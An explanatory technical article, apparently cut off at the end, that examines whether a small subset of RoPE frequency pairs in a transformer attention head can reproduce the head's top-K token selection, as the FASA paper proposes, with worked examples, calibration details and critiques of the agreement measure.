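# Whether a few attention dimensions can reproduce which tokens a full attention head selects

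## How an attention head scores tokens

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer until it can predict the next token from it. Most current models use the transformer design, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. In a transformer, information passes from one token to another only through attention, which is carried out by units called heads. Mistral-7B, a fairly small open model, has 1,024 heads. For each new token, every head computes a score for every earlier token, and the scores determine how much each earlier token contributes to the head's output. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed in *FASA* that a small part of this computation selects nearly the same tokens as the full computation.

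### Queries, keys and values

A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The query belongs to the token receiving information, the key determines how well another token matches that query, and the value is what the matching token passes on. Queries and keys have the same length d, called the head dimension, which was 64 in the original transformer and is now commonly 128.

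An attention head scores a past token by taking the dot product of the current query and that token's key, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. This equals the norm (length) of the query times the norm of the key times the cosine of the angle between them. The score is large and positive when two long vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. Below, "full-head score" means this dot product taken over all d dimensions.

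To turn scores into weights, the head divides each by √d and applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and then divides by the total:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{s_i/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores make the softmax's gradients so small that the head barely learns. In a model that generates text, the head also sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so only the current token and those before it get any weight.

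The keys and values of past tokens stay the same while the model generates new ones, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. With d = 128, each set of keys and values in a layer takes 256 numbers per token, and a model has many sets, though in many models several heads share one. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the model has to read all of it for each token it generates. Wang and colleagues point out that with long inputs, the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory. It would therefore be useful to know which tokens will matter before reading the whole cache.

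### Where the weight goes

Usually few of them do. Part of the reason is the exponential in the softmax. Suppose that one token's score, after the division by √d, is 10 higher than the scores of 10,000 others, which are all equal. Since e to the tenth power is about 22,000, that one token gets 69% of the weight and the ten thousand share the rest. (With a lead of 5 it would get only 1.5%, so concentration depends on the head having learned to produce large gaps.)

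According to *CSAttention* (2026), most of a trained head's attention weights are close to zero in long contexts, and a small fraction of the keys receives nearly all the weight. *You Only Index Once* (2026) reports that 2,048 selected tokens, one in sixteen, captured roughly 80% of the weight that full attention assigns. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a share of about 95 to 98% for the tokens of a question about a fact hidden in a long prompt, in the four layers examined. Both measurements come from architectures designed to select tokens, so the exact percentages may not hold for an ordinary model.

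The few heavily weighted tokens are often not the relevant ones. A lot of weight goes to the first token or first few tokens of the text, whatever they are. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named these tokens attention sinks. In the paper's tests, keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache of Llama-2-13B raised its perplexity on a long book (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model can hardly have depended on their meaning.

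Their explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head that finds no good match still has to put its weight somewhere. The first tokens are convenient because every later token can attend to them. Later work supports this. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its weight on the marker that opens the text. That marker's value vector is very short, so attending to this sink adds almost nothing to the token's vector. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, studied a similar simple task, in which a model must output an average when a trigger token appears and zero otherwise. Ran-Milo proved that a single-layer softmax model can get the error close to zero only by putting almost all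 its weight on the first token whenever there is no trigger. Attention without the normalisation can solve the same task without a sink.

Sinks are therefore a product of the architecture, and changing the architecture can remove them. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token received an average of 46.7% of the attention weight in their baseline model. This fell to 4.8% after they added a learned gate that can shut off a head's output directly. A sink can attach to either the opening marker or the first position. When *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the marker with the sixteenth token, a sink appeared at the marker's new position and another remained at the first position.

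The other large share of attention weight goes to the most recent tokens, a pattern called recency bias. In *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) averaged attention weights over the heads of two models reading encyclopedia text and found them markedly higher for the current token and its near neighbours. In *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023) showed that this bias can be a problem, because relevant information gets less attention on average when it appears earlier in the context. But they also found that a relevant document still gets more attention than an irrelevant one at the same position, so attention depends on content as well as position.

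*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured how all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B distribute attention weight over 2,048-token stretches of novels. About 60% of the weight went to sinks, defined broadly to include the opening marker, the first 64 positions, line breaks and any key with more than 5% of a stretch's weight. Of the remaining weight, a little over half went to tokens at most 64 places back, 18.4% to content words further back, and 17.3% to function words further back. The balance could differ in much longer texts, but a head's highest-scoring tokens are clearly a mixture, and only some of them score highly because of their meaning.

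### How position enters the score

A plain dot product ignores token position, so reordering the keys would leave each key's score unchanged. Models today usually add position information with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021). *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls RoPE the most common choice both for standard multi-head attention and for the variant in which groups of heads share keys.

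RoPE splits the d dimensions of a query or key into d/2 pairs, called frequency pairs here and "frequency chunks" in the FASA paper. It treats the two numbers in a pair as the coordinates of an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed frequency. Each pair has its own frequency. Su and colleagues pair neighbouring dimensions, while other implementations, such as the one in *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), pair each dimension in the first half of the vector with the corresponding dimension in the second half. The choice makes no difference to the mathematics.

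Take a single frequency pair, number l, with frequency θ_l. Before the rotation, the query's arrow has norm ‖q_l‖ and points in direction α, and the key's arrow has norm ‖k_l‖ and points in direction β. The query's token is at position m and the key's at position n. RoPE turns the first arrow to α + mθ_l and the second to β + nθ_l, and leaves both norms as they were. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their norms and the cosine of the angle between them, and that angle is now

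$$(\alpha + m\theta_l) - (\beta + n\theta_l) = (\alpha - \beta) + (m - n)\,\theta_l .$$

The difference α − β is the content angle, φ_l. The difference m − n is the distance between the tokens, Δ. Because a dot product is a sum over entries, and RoPE never mixes one pair with another, the full-head score is the sum of what the pairs contribute:

$$s = \sum_{l=0}^{d/2-1} \|q_l\|\,\|k_l\|\,\cos(\varphi_l + \Delta\,\theta_l)$$

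*HiSA* (Borbely, Salzmann and Verscheure, 2026) uses this form but also divides by √d. Each term is a pair score, and the d/2 pair scores add up exactly to the full-head score.

In the formula, the tokens' content affects the score through the norms and the content angle, while position enters only through the rotation Δθ_l. This rotation depends only on the distance between the tokens, so moving both a hundred places along without changing their vectors leaves the score the same. At any distance, the size of a pair score is at most ‖q_l‖‖k_l‖. "Content" here means everything the query and key hold before the rotation, which can include traces of position because hiding later tokens gives earlier layers some information about order.

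### How fast the pairs turn

The frequencies are fixed at θ_l = b^(−2l/d), where b is a constant called the base. Su and colleagues set it to 10,000. A head with d = 128 has 64 pairs, numbered 0 to 63. Pair 0 turns by one radian per token, so it completes a full turn every 2π (about 6.3) tokens. Each successive pair turns more slowly by a factor of about 1.15, and pair 63 takes about 54,400 tokens to complete a turn.

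| Pair | Tokens per full turn, base 10,000 | Tokens per full turn, base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 63 | 167 |
| 32 | 628 | 4,443 |
| 48 | 6,283 | about 118,000 |
| 63 | about 54,400 | about 2.6 million |

Fast pairs turn many times within the context, while slow pairs barely turn. Suppose the query's arrow in some pair has norm 2, the key's has norm 3, and the content angle is zero. The pair score is then 6 at distance 0. If the pair is the fastest, the score falls to −5.9 at distance 3 and returns to 5.8 at distance 6. If it is the slowest (at base 10,000), the score is still 5.96 at distance 1,000 and reaches zero only after a quarter of a turn, at a distance of about 13,600 tokens.

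Many current models use a base larger than 10,000. Raising the base is a standard way to prepare a model for longer texts, and *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* argues that the base limits the length a model can really handle. The table's last column shows that a larger base slows every pair except the first, which always turns one radian per token. The same pair can be fast in one model and slow in another. In a text of 4,096 tokens, 18 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn at base 10,000, compared with 32 at base 500,000.

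Models probably learn recency bias rather than getting it from RoPE itself. Su and colleagues presented "long-term decay" as a property of RoPE, but they derived only an upper bound on the size of the score. This bound tends to fall with distance, but the score can vary in many ways below it. *LLM Biases* (2026) considers two tokens with identical keys at different distances. Their scores generally differ, but which is higher depends on how the cosines of all the pairs combine, so the nearer token doesn't always score higher. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) likewise argues that decay with distance is unlikely to be the main reason RoPE works. Peysakhovich and Lerer also think recency bias is learned, and attribute it to habits of attention acquired in pretraining.

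### The top-K set

For a given query, the top-K set is the set of the K tokens with the highest scores. Take a head whose current token has six tokens before it, and leave the current token itself out. The scores, already divided by √d, are:

| Past token | (opening marker) | The | cat | chased | the | mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

With K = 3, the top-K set is the opening marker, "cat" and "mouse", which receive about 83%, 11% and 4% of the softmax weight. Neither the softmax nor the division by √d changes the order of the scores, so ranking by score or by weight gives the same set. The opening marker is a sink in this example, and a strong sink will be in almost every top-K set for its head, whatever the query.

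The top-K set records only which tokens have the K highest scores. If the marker's score fell from 6.0 to 4.1, the set would stay the same, but the three weights would become roughly 43%, 39% and 14%, and the output would be quite different. Swapping the scores of "cat" and "mouse" would not change the set either. Any list of scores over the same tokens has a top-K set, including the scores from a single frequency pair.

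## What the hypothesis claims

Because the frequency pairs in a head rotate at very different speeds, Wang and colleagues expect them to do different jobs. They sort the pairs into two classes. Contextual pairs are a small subset that identifies the tokens relevant to the current query. Structural pairs are the remaining majority, which mainly produce recency bias and attention sinks. The hypothesis is that a few contextual pairs can reproduce the token selection of the whole head. Instead of adding up all d/2 pair scores, one adds up only those in a small set D,

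$$\tilde{s} = \sum_{l \in D} \|q_l\|\,\|k_l\|\cos(\varphi_l + \Delta\,\theta_l),$$

and takes the K tokens with the highest partial sums. Each head has its own D, which Wang and colleagues choose once from sample text and then use for every query. D usually holds 16 pairs, out of 64 in a typical head.

Wang and colleagues don't always claim the same thing. Their formal statement is about scores: the partial sum approximates the full dot product. Their main measurement compares only the sets of selected tokens, so their evidence bears most directly on the claim about selection. In a comment to the ICLR chairs, they went further and called a small subset of pairs "sufficient for contextual understanding". ICLR accepted the paper, though the area chair wrote that the idea "remains primarily empirical, with limited theoretical grounding".

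The two classes are also rougher than their names suggest. According to *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, training pushed the norms of many medium and fast pairs in Gemma 7B towards zero. Such pairs add little to any score, so they are idle rather than structural. The paper also found that the fastest pairs in the apostrophe head described earlier help to detect an apostrophe one place back, which depends on content as well as position. It tentatively suggested that a band of slow pairs produces the head's attention to the opening marker, which is a sink. It is therefore safest to read "structural" as "not in D" until someone shows what a given pair does.

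### When a selection depends on context

The hypothesis is testable only if "contextual" means that the selection changes when the content changes and the positions stay fixed. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition of this kind, based on what happens to a head's scores when the vectors used to make its keys are shuffled among the past positions. The head acts positionally if each score stays with its position, and symbolically if each score moves with its vector.

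In the earlier example, "cat" scored 4.0 in third place and "mouse" scored 3.0 in sixth. If the two words swapped places, a positional head would give 4.0 to "mouse" because it is now third, while a symbolic head would still give 4.0 to "cat".

Urrutia and colleagues proved that a head can be both only if it selects nothing. Let δ_pos be the change in a position's score after a shuffle, and δ_sym the change in a vector's score. Averaging over all shuffles and past tokens,

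$$\mathrm{Var}(s) \le \mathrm{mean}(\delta_{\text{pos}}^2) + \mathrm{mean}(\delta_{\text{sym}}^2).$$

If both averages are near zero, all the scores are nearly equal. The proof covers any scoring function, so it also applies to a single frequency pair. A pair is exactly positional if every key has the same arrow before rotation. It is symbolic if it doesn't rotate, and a pair that rotates slowly is close to symbolic. Most real pairs will be somewhere in between.

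A selection can pass this test even if the selected tokens are irrelevant to the query. When researchers moved the opening marker to sixteenth place, a sink appeared at its new position. This is symbolic behaviour by this definition, although the marker contains no information about the query. A stricter test would also change the query and check whether the selection moves to the tokens relevant to the new one.

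Agreement with the full head is a separate test. The head's top-K set contains attention sinks and recent tokens, and a pair can score well partly by matching those. Wang and colleagues nevertheless use agreement to find contextual pairs, so a pair they call dominant is not necessarily contextual.

### The argument in three premises

The argument assumes that pairs have different roles because they rotate at different speeds. Urrutia and colleagues measured how each pair in Gemma 2 responds to shuffled content, using a list of 256 people and their favourite colours followed by a question about one person. Symbolic heads relied mostly on slow pairs and positional heads on moderately fast ones. The fastest pairs scored high on both the positional and symbolic measures, but with nearly uniform attention, as the theorem requires.

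There is also a theoretical reason to expect a difference. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, show that for a fixed query and key, the summed contribution of the fast pairs averages close to zero over a long range of distances but still fluctuates from one distance to the next. These fluctuations can cause what they call semantic reversal. For a query about a country, the key for "France" might score higher than the key for "chair" at one distance and lower at another.

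*The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) compares models trained with and without RoPE on a controlled task to test whether rotation causes the difference. In the models with RoPE, removing the first few dimensions, which rotate fastest, hardly affected the loss, while removing the last few raised it greatly. The models without RoPE did not show this pattern.

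The next premise is that content-based selection is concentrated in a few pairs. *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports strong concentration in a single-layer model with one head, which had to determine whether a special token fell inside a given interval. With standard RoPE, the head used mainly its second pair and made little use of the others. But this task depends on position as much as content, so the result shows that a head can rely on a few pairs, not that those pairs select by meaning. A pair can also contribute the most to the scores without affecting the selection, for example by adding 50 to every token's score. Testing the premise therefore requires measuring how much a pair's score varies between tokens and whether that variation follows their content.

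Finally, the argument holds only if dropping the other pairs leaves the selected tokens nearly unchanged. Concentration doesn't guarantee this, because many small contributions can add up. Suppose the scores from 64 pairs vary independently across tokens, with a standard deviation of 3 for each of 8 pairs and 1 for each of the other 56. Variances add, so the 8 pairs supply 72 units of variance and the other 56 pairs supply 56. The sum over the 8 pairs therefore has a correlation of only 0.75 with the full-head score, even though each of them has three times the standard deviation of any other pair.

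The exact condition for an unchanged top-K set is that, for every selected token i and rejected token j,

$$s_i - s_j > r_i - r_j,$$

where s is the full-head score and r is the part of it that comes from the dropped pairs. Tokens far above the cutoff are usually safe, while those near it can easily change places. The direct test is to recompute the set without the dropped pairs and count the changes.

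Borbely and colleagues provide some indirect support for the hypothesis. They trained small models from scratch in which a pair of dimensions counts towards a score only while its rotation between the two tokens is below 90°. At a context of 4,096 tokens, a model with 135 million parameters computed 29% of the usual query-key products and reached a validation loss of 2.880, against 2.906 with the full product. Much of the full score is evidently unnecessary. However, these models used all their pairs for the nearest tokens and learned under the restriction from the start, whereas the hypothesis concerns one fixed subset at every distance in a model that learned with all its pairs.

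### Set, ranking, weights and output

"Reproducing" a head's behaviour can mean at least four things:

| What the few pairs recover | What has to match |
|---|---|
| The top-K set | Which K tokens have the highest scores |
| The ranking | The order of all the tokens |
| The attention weights | The gaps between scores, which the softmax turns into weights |
| The head's output | The weighted sum of the value vectors |

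The same weights guarantee the same ranking, and therefore the same top-K set for every K. They also guarantee the same output. Wrong weights can still give the right output if the values happen to be alike, but this isn't guaranteed. Approximate weights are not always good enough, because a small error on a token with a long value vector can noticeably change the output.

The six tokens from the earlier example show how far apart these claims are. Suppose a few pairs give the partial sums in the third column, with all scores already divided by √d:

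| Past token | Full-head score | Partial sum | Full weight | Weight from partial sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (opening marker) | 6.0 | 2.0 | 83.4% | 38.9% |
| The | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3% | 6.4% |
| cat | 4.0 | 1.5 | 11.3% | 23.6% |
| chased | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6% | 7.8% |
| the | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| mouse | 3.0 | 1.2 | 4.2% | 17.5% |

The partial sums recover the whole ranking, including the top-3 set, but the weights are far off. With fewer terms in the sum, the gaps between the tokens' scores are smaller, so the softmax spreads the weight more evenly. If "cat" and "mouse" each have a value of 10 and the other tokens have a value of zero, the head's output rises from 1.54 to 4.10.

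Now suppose the partial sums only choose the three tokens, and the head then computes full scores for those three. The output is 1.56, almost exactly right. Wang and colleagues' method works this way. They report that using the partial sums directly as attention scores caused "catastrophic performance degradation", which is evidence against the claim about weights, at least when the sums are uncorrected. A correction might help, since multiplying the partial sums by 3 in the example gives the three main tokens 75%, 17% and 7% of the weight, much closer to the real figures. The few pairs can therefore hold useful information about the weights even when their sums don't work as scores directly.

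### Neighbouring claims

The hypothesis concerns how much of the query and key one needs to find the tokens that matter to a head. It doesn't follow from the better-known observation that a few tokens receive most of a head's attention weight, because a head could put 99% of its weight on ten tokens and still need all 64 pairs to identify them.

Another established idea is that a few heads do most of the retrieval, attending to needed information far back in the context. Wang and colleagues make a claim about the inside of every head, whether or not it retrieves anything. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) combines the two ideas by starting with retrieval heads and proposing to select tokens for them in a smaller space made from their slow pairs. Success there would support the hypothesis for retrieval heads but wouldn't show whether other heads behave the same way.

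Keys may also lie near a low-dimensional subspace, so that a few directions describe most of the differences between them. Loki, which Borbely and colleagues group with FASA, uses this to estimate scores with less computation before computing full products for the selected tokens. But these directions can mix many frequency pairs. If, ignoring rotation, each key repeated its own two numbers in every pair, all the keys would lie in a plane. A query could still weight each pair differently, so no single pair would have to give the same ranking as the whole head. The keys alone also don't determine which directions matter, since a direction in which they differ greatly is irrelevant to a query with no component along it.

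The hypothesis is specifically about pairs, too. Wang and colleagues tried selecting single dimensions, and performance collapsed. RoPE's geometry suggests why. One coordinate of a rotated pair contributes

$$\|q_l\|\,\|k_l\|\cos(\alpha + m\theta_l)\cos(\beta + n\theta_l),$$

which depends on the absolute positions m and n. Only when the head adds the other coordinate does the result depend on the distance alone.

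### The earlier findings behind the hypothesis

Wang and colleagues cite two earlier findings. *Round and Round We Go!* proposed that in Gemma 7B, fast pairs build positional patterns and slow pairs carry meaning. The second finding is that unusually large values are concentrated in certain query and key dimensions. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that some pairs matter more than others.

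For the large values, Wang and colleagues cite *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which is mainly about the hidden state, the vector that passes from layer to layer, rather than the queries and keys that a head makes from it. In Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues found at most four huge entries among about 40,000, always in the same two dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Setting the four to zero destroyed the model's predictions, but setting them to their average values left its perplexity on one test corpus unchanged at 5.47. These entries therefore act as constants that hardly depend on the input, and Sun and colleagues link them to attention sinks. That would be structural behaviour under Wang and colleagues' own classification.

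*Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, by Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), is a better source for the claim. They took the norm of each dimension's entries over the whole text, and called a dimension massive if its norm was more than five times the average across the head's dimensions. Massive values appeared in query and key vectors but not in value vectors, and clustered in the dimension pairs that RoPE rotates slowly. All the RoPE models examined had them, but models without RoPE, such as GPT-2 and OPT, did not.

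Jin and colleagues then replaced massive query and key entries with an average value while the model read its prompt. As a control, they did the same to non-massive entries. These are the accuracies for Llama-3-8B:

| Task | Unchanged | Massive values replaced | Other values replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 76.9% | 4.0% | 77.4% |
| Finding a 48-character passkey in the prompt | 100% | 0% | 100% |
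| Judging film reviews (IMDB) | 95.4% | 11.0% | 95.4% |
| Recalling facts about cities | 99.4% | 88.2% | 99.4% |
| Recalling facts about celebrities | 95.0% | 73.0% | 95.5% |

They conclude that massive values are crucial for using information in the context and much less so for recalling facts from training. This pattern fits the hypothesis because it places an ability that depends on context in a few slow dimensions. But the damage was probably broader. Guessing whether a review is positive or negative should give about 50%, so a score of 11% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Its text on this task also became highly repetitive. The control was also a mild intervention, because the version they describe in detail replaced the smallest entries, which contribute little to any score.

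The experiment also does not show what the massive values were doing. They may help a head find relevant tokens, or they may maintain its attention sinks, as the slow band in Gemma's apostrophe head seems to do. Disrupting the sinks could ruin a model's answers even if other dimensions did all the content matching. Distinguishing these explanations would require replacing the massive values and checking which tokens drop out of each head's top-K set.

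## Measuring how well one pair matches the full head

Wang and colleagues decide which pairs belong in D by comparing top-K sets. For each query, they rank all the tokens so far by the full-head score, and again by the score of a single pair. They count the tokens that appear in both top-K sets and divide by K. The result is the pair's contextual agreement:

$$\mathrm{CA}_K(l) = \frac{\left|\,\mathrm{Top}_K(s)\cap \mathrm{Top}_K(s_l)\,\right|}{K}$$

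Here s is the list of full-head scores, s_l is the list of scores from pair l, and the bars mean the number of tokens in the overlap. Averaging over many queries gives each pair a value between 0 and 1. Both sets have K tokens, so the overlap is the same share of the head's set as of the pair's.

The formula for this measure never uses attention weights, so the slides for the paper overstate what it shows when they say it measures how well a pair's "attention distribution" matches the full head's.

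The earlier paper *SparQ Attention* (Ribar, Chelombiev and colleagues, 2023) gives a good reason to ignore the weights. SparQ uses its estimated scores mainly to choose tokens, as FASA does, so what matters is whether they pick the right ones. The paper checks this with "top-k agreement". SparQ estimates the scores from the few largest entries of each query, so unlike FASA, it picks new dimensions for every query.

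### An example with six tokens

Take a head with only three pairs, and let K = 2.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 | Top 2 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2, 5 | 1 |
| Pair B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3, 1 | 0 |
| Pair C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6, 1 | 0 |
| Full head | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 3 | 2, 5 | |

Pair A alone selects the same two tokens as the full head, so its agreement is 1. Pairs B and C select neither token, so their agreement is 0. They still raise the scores of tokens 1 and 6 from 0 to 3, which would affect the softmax weights and any larger top-K set.

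### The calibration procedure

Wang and colleagues choose the pairs for each head as follows:

1. Run the model on a little sample text and let it generate an answer.
2. At each generated token, compute every head's full scores and record its top-K set.
3. Compute the scores from each of the head's pairs alone, and the agreement of each pair.
4. Average each pair's agreement over all the generated tokens.
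5. In each head, keep the F pairs with the highest averages.

Calibration doesn't change the model's weights, and the sample can be tiny. For their tests on long documents, they used a single example from a set of questions about scientific papers. In their replies to the ICLR reviewers, they compared calibration on two question-answer pairs with calibration on ten, and the two selections shared 81.7% of their frequency pairs. (Two random choices of 16 pairs out of 64 would share 25% on average.) The choice of K in calibration also made little difference. With K at 128, 256, 512 or 1,024, the average test score stayed between 43.9 and 44.5.

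### Good pairs and good groups

Step 3 tests each pair alone, but FASA uses the pairs together. Suppose K = 1 and a head has two pairs, D with scores (3, 2, 0) and E with scores (0, 2, 3). D selects token 1 and E selects token 3. The full head adds these scores to get (3, 4, 3), so it selects token 2. Each pair alone has an agreement of 0 with the full head, even though the two together match it exactly.

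The procedure can't detect this, because it looks for the set with the largest sum of single-pair agreements:

$$D = \underset{|D|=F}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathrm{mean}\Big[\sum_{l\in D}\mathrm{CA}_K(l)\Big]$$

The largest sum always comes from the F pairs with the highest individual averages, so calibration takes little compute. Ideally, calibration would instead maximise the group's agreement, which is the overlap between the full head's top-K set and the top-K set of the pairs' summed scores. But a head with 64 pairs has about 490 trillion possible groups of 16, too many to try.

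If every pair in a group has an agreement of 1 on some query, the group does too: each selected token beats each rejected token in every pair, and therefore in the sum. Below 1 there is no such guarantee, and in the worst case the procedure picks exactly the wrong group. Here is a head with four pairs, with K = 2 and F = 2:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 | Agreement |
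|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair G | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pair H | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pair I | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pair J | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Full head | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| G + H | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I + J | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The procedure keeps G and H, whose sum selects tokens 3 and 4, and drops I and J, whose sum would have selected the correct tokens, 1 and 2.

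These numbers are contrived, and real heads are probably much less awkward, but the possibility affects how to read the results. Wang and colleagues measure the agreement of the chosen group afterwards, and those figures are a lower limit on what the best group of the same size could achieve. If the figures are low, the hypothesis may still be right, because the search may have missed a better group. Low agreement for a single pair is also weak evidence that the pair is structural, since pairs like D and E may be useful only together.

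### How much agreement to expect by chance

An agreement figure means little without both K and the length of the text, because these determine how much agreement to expect by chance. If a pair's ranking were unrelated to the full head's, each token in the head's top-K set would have a K/n chance of also being in the pair's set, where n is the number of tokens in the text, so the expected agreement would be K/n. With K = 256 and n = 4,000, this is 6.4%, and most single queries would come within three percentage points of it. In a text of 300 tokens, it would be 85%.

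*Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* ran into a similar problem. That 2021 paper compared the top positions of different quantities in translation and classification models, and found raw agreement hard to interpret because sentence lengths varied between datasets. It rescaled the measure, using a second copy of the model trained from another random seed as a reference. For contextual agreement, a simple correction would be

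$$\frac{\mathrm{CA}_K - K/n}{1 - K/n},$$

which is 0 at the chance level and 1 for a perfect match. The correction matters most when K is large. The agreement of Wang and colleagues' groups of 16 pairs rises from 55.3% at K = 64 to 81.4% at K = 2,048, but random selection rises from 2.0% to 51.1%. After correction, the improvement is only from about 54% to 62%.

The reported figures for random selection are a little odd. Chance agreement should be proportional to K, but it triples from 6.4% at K = 512 to 19.1% at K = 768. The values for K = 768 and above fit texts of about 4,000 tokens, but texts of that length should give 12.8% at K = 512. Either the columns come from texts of different lengths or some entries are wrong.

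As K grows, the set usually includes more tokens with nearly equal scores, whose order changes easily. This lowers agreement, while the greater overlap expected by chance raises it. The measure also counts a miss the same whether the pair ranks the token just below the cutoff or last.

The selected pairs should also be compared with randomly chosen pairs, because perhaps any 16 pairs would do fairly well. The table of group agreements includes a baseline for randomly chosen tokens but not for randomly chosen pairs. *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026) ran this kind of check on 42 heads of a small Qwen model, comparing high-contribution dimensions with 1,000 matched subsets of ordinary dimensions. One could do the same for each head's D.

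### Agreement without content matching

A pair can score well partly by matching sinks and recent tokens, and rotation alone can be enough to match the recent tokens. If the query's arrow and all the keys' arrows have the same direction and length before rotation, the pair's score depends only on cos(Δθ), which falls steadily with distance until the pair has made half a turn. In a text shorter than that, the pair's top-K set is the latest K tokens. If a quarter of the head's top-K set is among those K tokens, the pair gets an agreement of 25% without any information about what the text means.

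The potential effect is large. Wang and colleagues also measured the agreement of a rule called Stream, which always keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. At K = 64 it reached 34.4%, against 43.0% for the sum of each head's best eight pairs. The pairs may well be finding different tokens from the rule, but the totals can't tell us. (At K = 2,048 the rule gets 53.9%, hardly better than chance, so this problem is worst for small K.)

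A simple control would be to remove the sinks and, say, the latest 64 tokens before ranking, then compare the full head's top K remaining tokens with the pair's. Any agreement above chance would have to come from more distant tokens that aren't sinks.

This still leaves tokens that a head favours for every query, such as names or headings. To detect those, one could compute the pair's scores with a query from the same position in a different prompt, then compare the result with the head's selection for the original query. If the agreement hardly falls, the pair isn't responding to the query. A contextual pair should lose most of its agreement in this test but keep most of it in the other one.

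### The objection about magnitude

An ICLR reviewer pointed out that agreement reflects the order of the scores rather than their size. A pair with low agreement might still contribute a lot to the full-head score, and it would be a mistake to dismiss it based on this measure.

In reply, Wang and colleagues took the 256 tokens with the highest full-head scores at each step and divided them into fifths. They then measured what share of each fifth a single pair recovered, averaging separately over dominant pairs and over pairs with an agreement below 0.15. For Llama-3.2-3B, the results were:

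| Tokens, by full-head score | Dominant pairs | Non-dominant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 82.4% | 4.6% |
| Second fifth | 79.1% | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 72.1% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 59.2% | 5.4% |
| Lowest fifth | 44.9% | 5.4% |

A dominant pair finds about 42 of the 51 highest-scoring tokens but only 23 of the 51 nearest the cutoff. The other three models tested show the same decline. This is consistent with mistakes mostly affecting tokens near the cutoff, which is favorable for FASA because those tokens usually get little weight. The non-dominant pairs recover about 5% everywhere, which is the chance level for a text of roughly 5,000 tokens.

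The definition of a dominant pair is not entirely clear here. The agreement threshold is 0.4 in the reply to one reviewer and 0.6 in the reply to another, yet both replies report the same results. The lower threshold seems more likely. The fifths are equal in size, so their average should equal the pairs' agreement at K = 256. That average is 67.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, which fits either threshold, but about 55% for Qwen2.5-14B, which would be impossible if every pair were above 0.6.

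Either threshold defines "dominant" much more narrowly than the calibration procedure, where every head has F dominant pairs by definition. Only 0.54% of the pairs in Llama-3.2-3B have an agreement above 0.4. Each head has 64 pairs, so there is about one such pair for every three heads, and most heads have none. The table describes these few exceptional pairs, and the typical pair in D has lower agreement.

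The reply also addresses a slightly different question from the reviewer's. It shows that dominant pairs find the tokens with large full-head scores, but it does not measure how much the non-dominant pairs contribute. A pair whose scores vary widely usually has a strong influence on the final ranking and therefore a high agreement. But pairs can cancel each other out, as I and J do for tokens 3 to 6 in the example above. Measuring how much each pair's score varies between tokens would settle the question. Sinks and very recent tokens are also likely to be in the highest fifth, so the 82.4% may be partly due to them.

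### Other measures

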